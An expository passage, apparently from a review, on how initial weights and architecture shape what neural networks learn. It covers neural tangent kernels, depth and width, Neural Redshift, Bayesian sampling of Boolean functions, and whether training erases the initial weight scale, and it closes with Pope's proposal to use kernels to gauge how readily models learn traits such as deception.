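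The project's claims about depth became more modest over time. The 2020 conference submission mentions deep ReLU networks in its title. The preprint from August of that year states that breakpoints move during training to match the target's curvature, an effect that "increases with depth", but the table it cites compares only shallow networks with 21 units. In the 2022 article, Sahs and colleagues omit that sentence and list the effect of depth among the open questions, although they still write in the abstract that they expect the approach to extend naturally to deep networks.

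### The neural tangent kernel

For deep networks, the counterpart of holding the breakpoints fixed is to assume that the output depends almost linearly on the weights. Near the initial weights θ₀,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ (∂f₀(x)/∂θₚ)(θₚ − θ₀ₚ),

with the sum running over every weight and bias. The derivatives take the place of the fixed ReLU outputs in the shallow regression. If they hardly change during training, the argument from Pythagoras applies again, and training ends at the perfect fit with the smallest total squared change in the weights.

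In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) to describe this kind of training:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ).

By the chain rule, gradient flow changes the output at the rate df(x)/dt = Σₙ Θ(x, xₙ)rₙ, where rₙ is the residual at data point xₙ. The kernel Θ(x, xₙ) therefore measures how strongly an error at xₙ changes the output at x.

If the depth is fixed and every layer becomes infinitely wide, then with suitable scaling the kernel Θ approaches a function that depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, and Θ stays constant during training. The final function is f₀(x) + Σ cₙΘ(x, xₙ), where f₀ is the network's function before training, the xₙ are the training inputs, and the coefficients cₙ are chosen to fit the data.

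*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) derives how networks change throughout training in the infinite-width limit, and finds that this describes finite-width networks well in a variety of settings, including a wide residual network. It also shows that trained networks and random networks that happen to fit the data follow different Gaussian processes. Sampling untrained networks and keeping those that fit the data would therefore not in general reproduce gradient descent, even at infinite width.

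### The tent data with two hidden layers

For two hidden layers we can write the kernel down. Let the first-layer weights and biases have equal spread, give the second layer He's variance and no biases, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between (x, 1) and (x′, 1). Define

J(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/π and G(ρ) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

J converts the correlation between a unit's inputs at x and x′ into the correlation one layer later. G is twice the probability that a unit is active at both points. For wide layers in the ordinary parametrisation, the kernel is proportional to

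ℓℓ′[ J(J(ρ)) + J(ρ)G(J(ρ)) ],

where ℓ and ℓ′ are the lengths of (x, 1) and (x′, 1). The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the weights between the two hidden layers. The first-layer weights contribute nothing in the limit.

For the tent data, these kernels predict the following outputs at x = 0.5 from a flat start:

| Weights trained | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
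|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 0.641 | 0.607 |
| All weights | 0.641 | 0.541 |

The linear spline gives 0.5, so a second layer moves the prediction most of the way from the smooth curve to the tent. This happens because of how J and G behave when the angle θ between two inputs is small. J is approximately 1 − θ²/2 + θ³/(3π) and G is approximately 1 − θ/π. The cubic term in J gives the trained function its cubic pieces, while the linear term in G gives it kinks at the data points. The term with G vanishes in a wide shallow network with the ordinary parametrisation, where it comes from the input weights, but it remains in a network with a second hidden layer, where it comes from the middle weights.

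Each second-layer breakpoint still moves very little in this limit, but the many tiny shifts add up to a change in the function. The breakpoints therefore can't be treated as fixed, unlike breakpoints that barely move in a shallow network.

Further layers change much less. Applying J twice gives 1 − θ²/2 + 2θ³/(3π), so the coefficient of the cubic term doubles but the power remains three. Applying G after J keeps the linear term. In 2020 Alberto Bietti and Francis Bach generalised this observation, proving that for fully connected ReLU networks of any fixed depth, the kernel's penalty on high-frequency waves grows with the same power of the frequency as with one hidden layer. Their comparison uses the NTK parametrisation, in which the input weights are trained too, so one hidden layer already produces kinks.

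Depth still changes the predictions for a small dataset. In the NTK parametrisation, the output for the tent data at x = 0.5 is 0.561 with one hidden layer and 0.515 with two. But added depth does not give the network access to a new class of functions. The kernel penalises Telgarsky's sawtooth as a high-frequency function, even though a small deep network can represent it exactly. If deep networks learn such functions better than shallow ones, the infinite-width kernel can't explain why.

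The activation function can matter more as layers are added. At x = −1 and x = 1, the inputs to a first-layer ReLU unit are uncorrelated, but J raises the correlation to 0.32 in the second layer, 0.49 in the third and 0.60 in the fourth. In *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, Dunbar and Aaronson prove that wide untrained networks have nearly independent outputs, under common settings, if the activation function averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but the ReLU and the GELU, a smooth relative of it, do not, and their outputs stay well correlated. Untrained tanh networks can therefore be close to random functions in cases where ReLU networks vary slowly.

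### When depth is large compared with width

The kernel is predictable only if the width is much larger than the depth. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), Hanin and Nica prove that the standard deviation of a random ReLU network's kernel grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. If depth and width go to infinity together, the kernel stays random.

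The source of the exponential is easier to see in a simpler quantity, the sum of the squared outputs of all the units in a layer. In a He network without biases, this sum is multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n from one layer of n units to the next. After L layers, its variance relative to the squared mean is (1 + 5/n)^L − 1, which is about e^(5L/n) − 1. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

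| Hidden layers | Width 100 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 16% |
| 20 | 129% | 32% |
| 100 | about 1,140% | 80% |

When these percentages are large, a typical draw can fall well below the mean. At width 100 and depth 20, the median total is about 0.6 times the mean, because a few draws with very large totals pull the mean up. Most such networks therefore start out flatter than average, even under He's variances.

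Computing the kernel from the actual initial weights instead of their distribution removes the uncertainty about the draw, but the prediction still requires the kernel to stay fixed during training. Hanin and Nica prove that the average change in the kernel at the first step of stochastic gradient descent also grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. In a deep, narrow network, the initial kernel may therefore soon be out of date.

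### Other architectures

Computing the NTK requires only derivatives, so it can be computed for a convolutional network, a residual network or a transformer at its actual initial weights. Whether it predicts the trained network depends, as before, on how much the kernel changes during training.

Breakpoint counts carry over to only some architectures. Hanin and Rolnick note that their upper bounds extend to feed-forward networks with any pattern of connections, including ones that skip layers. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* reports similar average counts for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Transformers with smooth activation functions and softmax attention have no breakpoints to count.

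Sahs and colleagues point out that adding a straight line to the shallow formula gives a simple residual network, in which the input also reaches the output directly. The network then no longer needs ReLUs to represent that line. In a very wide network with the ordinary parametrisation, however, the direct connection is only one weight among thousands, so it changes little during training unless it has a higher learning rate.

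Even for plain ReLU networks, the average number of breakpoints contains much less information than the joint density available for one hidden layer. It doesn't show how large the bends are or how bends in different places depend on one another. Hanin and Rolnick left the variance of the count to later work. Two networks with the same number of breakpoints can compute very different functions, so the count alone isn't enough to predict which function training will produce.

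## Do trained deep networks keep the bias of their initial weights?

For deep networks of ordinary width, the evidence comes mostly from experiments. Sahs and colleagues repeated their test of spiky starts on networks with four hidden layers of eight units. Solving for the weights that make a deep network compute a given zigzag is hard, so they trained a copy of each randomly initialised network for 10,000 epochs to fit the zigzag. They then trained the original and the copy for 20,000 epochs on 20 random points from a simple target. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the test loss over five runs.

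| Target | Standard start | Spiky start |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 31.5 ± 7.1 | 122.0 ± 128.2 |
| Arctangent | 0.98 ± 0.94 | 32.6 ± 26.1 |
| Sawtooth | 148.1 ± 8.8 | 198.0 ± 170.9 |
| Cubic | 56.8 ± 98.9 | 191.6 ± 114.1 |
| Quadratic | 1.74 ± 1.30 | 46.0 ± 19.4 |
| Exponential | 1.34 ± 1.29 | 54.5 ± 37.8 |

Networks with the spiky start had a higher mean loss on all six targets. With only five runs, the difference is clear for the quadratic and the exponential, and borderline for the arctangent and the cubic. For the sine and the sawtooth, the spread among the spiky networks is larger than the difference in means. If the loss is again a sum over 401 grid points, the typical error on the quadratic, which ranges from 0 to 2, was about 0.34 with the spiky start and 0.07 with the other.

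The spiky networks had already been trained to fit the zigzag, though, so their starting weights were not random. That training changed the sizes of their weights and the positions of their bends as well as their initial function. The experiment therefore shows that a deep network can carry over features of an earlier task, but not that ordinary random weights have a lasting effect.

A preliminary experiment in *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) suggests the opposite. They trained networks on rapidly varying sine waves with two inputs, then on slower waves in another direction. The rapid variation faded sooner in ReLU networks than in tanh networks, and with enough further training it disappeared. They give no numbers. The two results may be compatible, because an old spike can fit between 20 data points without causing training error, whereas with denser data it would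 cause error.

### Sampling untrained networks

Most of *Neural Redshift* concerns networks that have had no training at all. Teney and colleagues drew random weights, evaluated each network on a 64-by-64 grid of inputs, and measured how complex the resulting function was in three ways:

- **Frequency.** They wrote the function as a sum of waves and took the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave. A function with strength 3 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 5 scores 2.
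- **Polynomial order.** This is the same calculation with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of increasing order, in place of waves.
- **Compressibility.** They rounded the outputs to ten levels and ran a Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm on them. The score is the size of the dictionary that the algorithm builds, which is small if patterns repeat.

The three measures agreed closely. ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight size tested, with almost no variation between draws of the weights. Networks with GELU and similar activation functions also had low complexity, but it rose slightly with more layers or larger weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size.

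Other components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept it low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, while changing the network's width had no effect.

ReLU networks' scores are insensitive to weight size partly because of how the three scores are defined. Multiplying every weight in a ReLU network without biases by the same positive number only multiplies the output by a constant, and none of the scores changes when the output is rescaled. Roughness does change, becoming 10,000 times larger when the output becomes 100 times larger, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that large initial weights leave a rough remainder in shallow networks.

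The same patterns appeared in an untrained GPT-2, a language model made of 12 transformer blocks. Teney and colleagues drew new random weights 1,000 times and generated a sequence of 100 tokens each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive with the model's usual GELU units, more so with ReLUs, and less so with tanh or sine units.

### Do trained networks follow the same ranking?

Teney and colleagues propose that an architecture's complexity after training is an increasing function of its complexity before training. They don't know the function, so their theory can rank architectures but can't predict how complex a particular trained network will be.

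One test of the ranking used a task where the label depends on the remainder when a sum of integers is divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often as the sum increases. The networks had four layers of width 128 and were trained with five random seeds. ReLU networks fit the training data for all three divisors but predicted new cases correctly only for 10. Networks with some other activation functions succeeded on all three when the constant multiplier in front of each activation was well chosen. The best multiplier for Gaussian activations grew as the task became harder, as the theory predicts. Still other activation functions failed at every multiplier, so matching the target's complexity is not enough to predict new cases correctly.

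In another test, each image of a handwritten digit came with a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with low initial complexity relied on the colour, the simpler cue. Accuracy on the digit was highest at a medium level of initial complexity.

These experiments change the architecture or the multiplier, which affects all of training, not just its starting point. Teney and colleagues therefore argue that the architecture determines how complex both the initial and final functions are, and that the initial function doesn't cause the final one's complexity. To support this, they trained networks to reproduce a photograph, then shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, so the detail of the image had depended on the exact arrangement of the weights. The tanh networks still computed more complex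 functions than at the start, because training had also changed the sizes of their weights.

One of their results doesn't fit this account. ReLU networks with different initial weight sizes learned visibly different versions of the photograph, although they were equally complex before training. Teney and colleagues suspect that large weights made training harder. Another possible explanation comes from the shallow theory, where the weight scale α can change the trained function without changing the initial one, so no measure applied only to the untrained function can detect its effect.

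### Boolean functions and Bayesian sampling

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis at Oxford had earlier studied Boolean functions of seven inputs, a case small enough for counting. Such a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2⁷ = 128 input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of them. The group sampled the weights of a small ReLU network ten billion times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up repeatedly, although even one repeat would be practically impossible if all functions were equally likely.

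Without such a preference, predictions would be no better than chance on average. If 64 of the 128 combinations are used for training, 2⁶⁴ functions fit them perfectly. If all of these functions were equally likely, the average accuracy on the other 64 combinations would be 50 per cent.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard, Henry Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis found that their networks' preference for a function falls roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits needed to describe the function. The number of functions that take K bits to describe grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but a preference of about this strength cancels that growth.

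They then weakened the preference by increasing the variance of the initial weights in tanh networks. With small weights, similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. With large weights, tanh acts almost like a switch, and small differences grow until the outputs look random. After training, networks that started with larger weights generalised worse on simple targets. This is strong evidence that the initial distribution can matter for a trained deep network, but the effect depends on the activation function. Given the results in *Neural Redshift*, we would expect larger initial weights to change the preferences of untrained ReLU networks much less.

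Sampling random weights predicts how a trained network behaves only if training picks functions roughly as often as sampling does. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They trained networks many times from different random weights and recorded how each one labelled a small test set, typically of 100 images. They then compared how often each labelling appeared with its *Bayesian posterior* probability, the probability that a random network gives that labelling, given that it fits the training data. The two were strongly correlated over many orders of magnitude.

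Even with a correlation of this kind, the probabilities of individual functions can differ greatly, and the comparison could include only labellings that turned up in training. The posterior probabilities also came from an infinite-width approximation. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* showed that even at infinite width, gradient descent and Bayesian sampling lead to different distributions. Sampling is therefore better at identifying which functions are likely than at giving their exact probabilities.

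### Directions that an architecture learns well

Complexity scores don't distinguish between directions in the input space. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, do so with a matrix they call the *average geometry*,

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and the average is over random initial weights and random inputs. Directions with large eigenvalues are those in which an untrained network's output typically changes fastest.

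For example, if a linear network averages two pixels before multiplying by a random weight, its output depends on x₁ + x₂ but not on x₁ − x₂. Its G has a zero eigenvalue in the direction (1, −1), and training cannot make the output depend on that direction. Convolutional networks with pooling have a milder version of this restriction. In an ordinary fully connected ReLU network, G is proportional to the identity matrix, so no direction has an advantage.

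Movahedi and colleagues prove that, for a linear convolutional network with one wide hidden layer and pooling, the geometry G initially changes in proportion to GSG, where S is the covariance matrix of the data. They conjecture that something similar holds for other architectures, and that directions with small eigenvalues barely change throughout training.

Their clearest test uses two classes arranged as concentric circles in a plane, with noise in all other directions. ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, learned to separate the circles when both axes of the plane had large eigenvalues. When one axis had a small eigenvalue, the network fitted the training data using the noise and failed on new data. A fully connected network with one hidden layer can learn to separate the circles in any plane.

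They also gave real photographs artificial labels that depended on one direction at a time. LeNet, ResNet18 and a vision transformer all reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but their test accuracy was lower for directions with smaller eigenvalues of GSG. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with circles, because small eigenvalues of GSG can also reflect directions in which the photographs themselves vary little.

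Choosing images by their alignment with G gave a small practical gain. Movahedi and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet18 reached 54.4 per cent accuracy when they kept the images best aligned with G and 52.4 per cent when they chose at random. The vision transformer reached 36.2 and 35.6 per cent, respectively.

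Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, applied a similar idea to networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. They computed G without training, using the network's outputs instead of its gradients. They then trained networks on sets of 10,000 images of 16 by 16 pixels, each set varying along only one eigenvector of G. They repeated each experiment five times, with a convolutional network and with transformers.

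The networks did best in directions with small eigenvalues, the opposite of what Movahedi and colleagues found for classifiers. Floros and colleagues suggest this may reflect a trade-off between classifying and generating, but leave the question open. They prove that in a simplified linear model, the noise in stochastic gradient descent near the optimum is proportional to the eigenvalue, so the model ends up less accurate in directions with large eigenvalues.

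They also rotated three real image collections to align them with the directions of small eigenvalues. This reduced a statistical distance between the generated images and the data. Without the rotation, many samples from a network trained on handwritten digits contained no digit. All these networks were small, and G mainly reflects the architecture, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of changing the initial weights within one architecture.

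### Untrained classifiers favour some classes

Untrained deep ReLU classifiers usually favour some classes over others, because their outputs at different inputs are correlated. For example, a wide network with He's variances, zero biases and two classes assigns two inputs at right angles to the same class with a probability of 60 per cent if it has one hidden layer and 84 per cent if it has ten. If the guesses were independent, the probability would be 50 per cent. The favoured class varies from one draw of the weights to the next.

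Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2026), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, prove a link between this *initial guessing bias* and the older theory of when gradients explode or vanish. For a large family of deep networks, the initialisation that makes training most efficient is biased towards some class. The example is consistent with this, since He's variances are chosen to keep signals steady from layer to layer, yet they produce a strong class preference.

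An untrained network's preference for some classes can disrupt early training. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, found that the disruption depends heavily on the loss function. Blurry and Piecewise-zero, two losses designed to tolerate wrong labels, could fail to move the network away from its initial guesses. With an ordinary loss, the effect need not last, because a network that gives almost every image the same label has large errors on the other classes, and training corrects them.

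### When training erases the initial scale

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of the initial weights still affects a deep network after training. They trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 25 initial weight scales between 0.1 and 2.5, with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds. For each method, they averaged test accuracy over the seeds and measured the gap between the best and worst scales.

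With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Every network still fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training data. The table shows how this accuracy gap changed with the training method.

| Training method | Gap with batches of 16 (points) | Gap with batches of 128 (points) |
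|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 at the lowest learning rate left the gap almost unchanged. A standard, well-tuned training recipe combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images. It removed the gap at a batch size of 128 and gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2 per cent.

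These networks use *batch normalisation*, which rescales each layer's signals, and this may be part of the explanation. Multiplying a normalised layer's weights by 25 leaves its output the same but divides the gradient by 25, so the relative change in the weights from one SGD step is 625 times smaller. The initial scale therefore acts much like α in the shallow theory. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so with Adam the factor is only about 25, which fits the smaller gap there.

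Das and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay with a model that has just two weights, a and b, and computes abx. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, just as it keeps v² − w² − b² constant in a shallow network. A weight penalty of strength λ shrinks this quantity as e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, one penalty gave λt ≈ 0.94, which would leave about 15 per cent of the initial value, and the accuracy gap was still 17.4 points. A penalty five times as strong would leave less than 0.01 per cent, and the gap fell below one point. (Both percentages ignore the gradual lowering of the learning rate during training.)

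The two-weight model is only a guide to a deep residual network, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments cover one dataset and one feature of the initial weights. Networks trained from different random draws can also have the same average accuracy but disagree about individual images. Das and colleagues cite SeedPrints, a 2026 method that can identify the random seed from which a large language model was trained, so some trace of the initial weights can survive even when it has no visible effect on accuracy.

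### The kernel changes with the labels

The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly an error at one input changes a network's output at another. In networks of ordinary width, this kernel changes during training.

When the network v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) is trained on the target 4x₁ from tiny random weights with v² = w₁² + w₂², it ends at v = w₁ = ±2 and w₂ = 0. The kernel is then 8x₁x₁′ + 4x₂x₂′, so if the two inputs vary equally, the network would correct a new error that depends on x₁ twice as fast as one that depends on x₂. At the start, the kernel was largest along the random direction of the initial weights (w₁, w₂), so the network has acquired its new bias towards x₁ from the labels.

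Larger networks behave similarly. In a 2022 instalment of his *Alignment Papers Roundup*, Quintin Pope describes two empirical studies that found that the kernel comes to align with the training labels: *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* and *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*. In one toy task, a network learned to tell whether points lay inside a disc, and the functions it could then learn most easily had taken on the disc's shape. Pope concludes that networks can learn inductive biases from data, and that many of these biases are probably far outside what a constant kernel can describe.

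This limits prediction more fundamentally than the erasure of the initial scale does, because a calculation from the initial weights alone can't include a bias that comes from the labels. The initial kernel can still be informative, since the second of these studies found that kernels can rank tasks by how easily a network learns them, even when they badly underestimate the network's performance.

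Pope also questions whether such theories describe the properties that matter most for AI safety. The kernel of a freshly initialised network gives a list of functions and how easily the network learns each one. We can order these functions by frequency, but it is much harder to order them by how much each would incline a model towards deception, power-seeking or, in Pope's own example, a liking for geese.

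He suggested studying the kernels of trained language models, because training has probably made meaningful behaviours easier to learn and therefore easier to find in the kernel. Even rough estimates might then be enough to compare how easily a model would learn different traits. He expected the calculation to be very difficult and had found no paper that attempted it.

Sadhika Malladi and colleagues later carried out part of this programme in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), computing tangent kernels for a pre-trained language model on 14 language tasks. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, the kernel often described further training well. They used standard tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, so they did not test whether a kernel can reveal a tendency towards deception.
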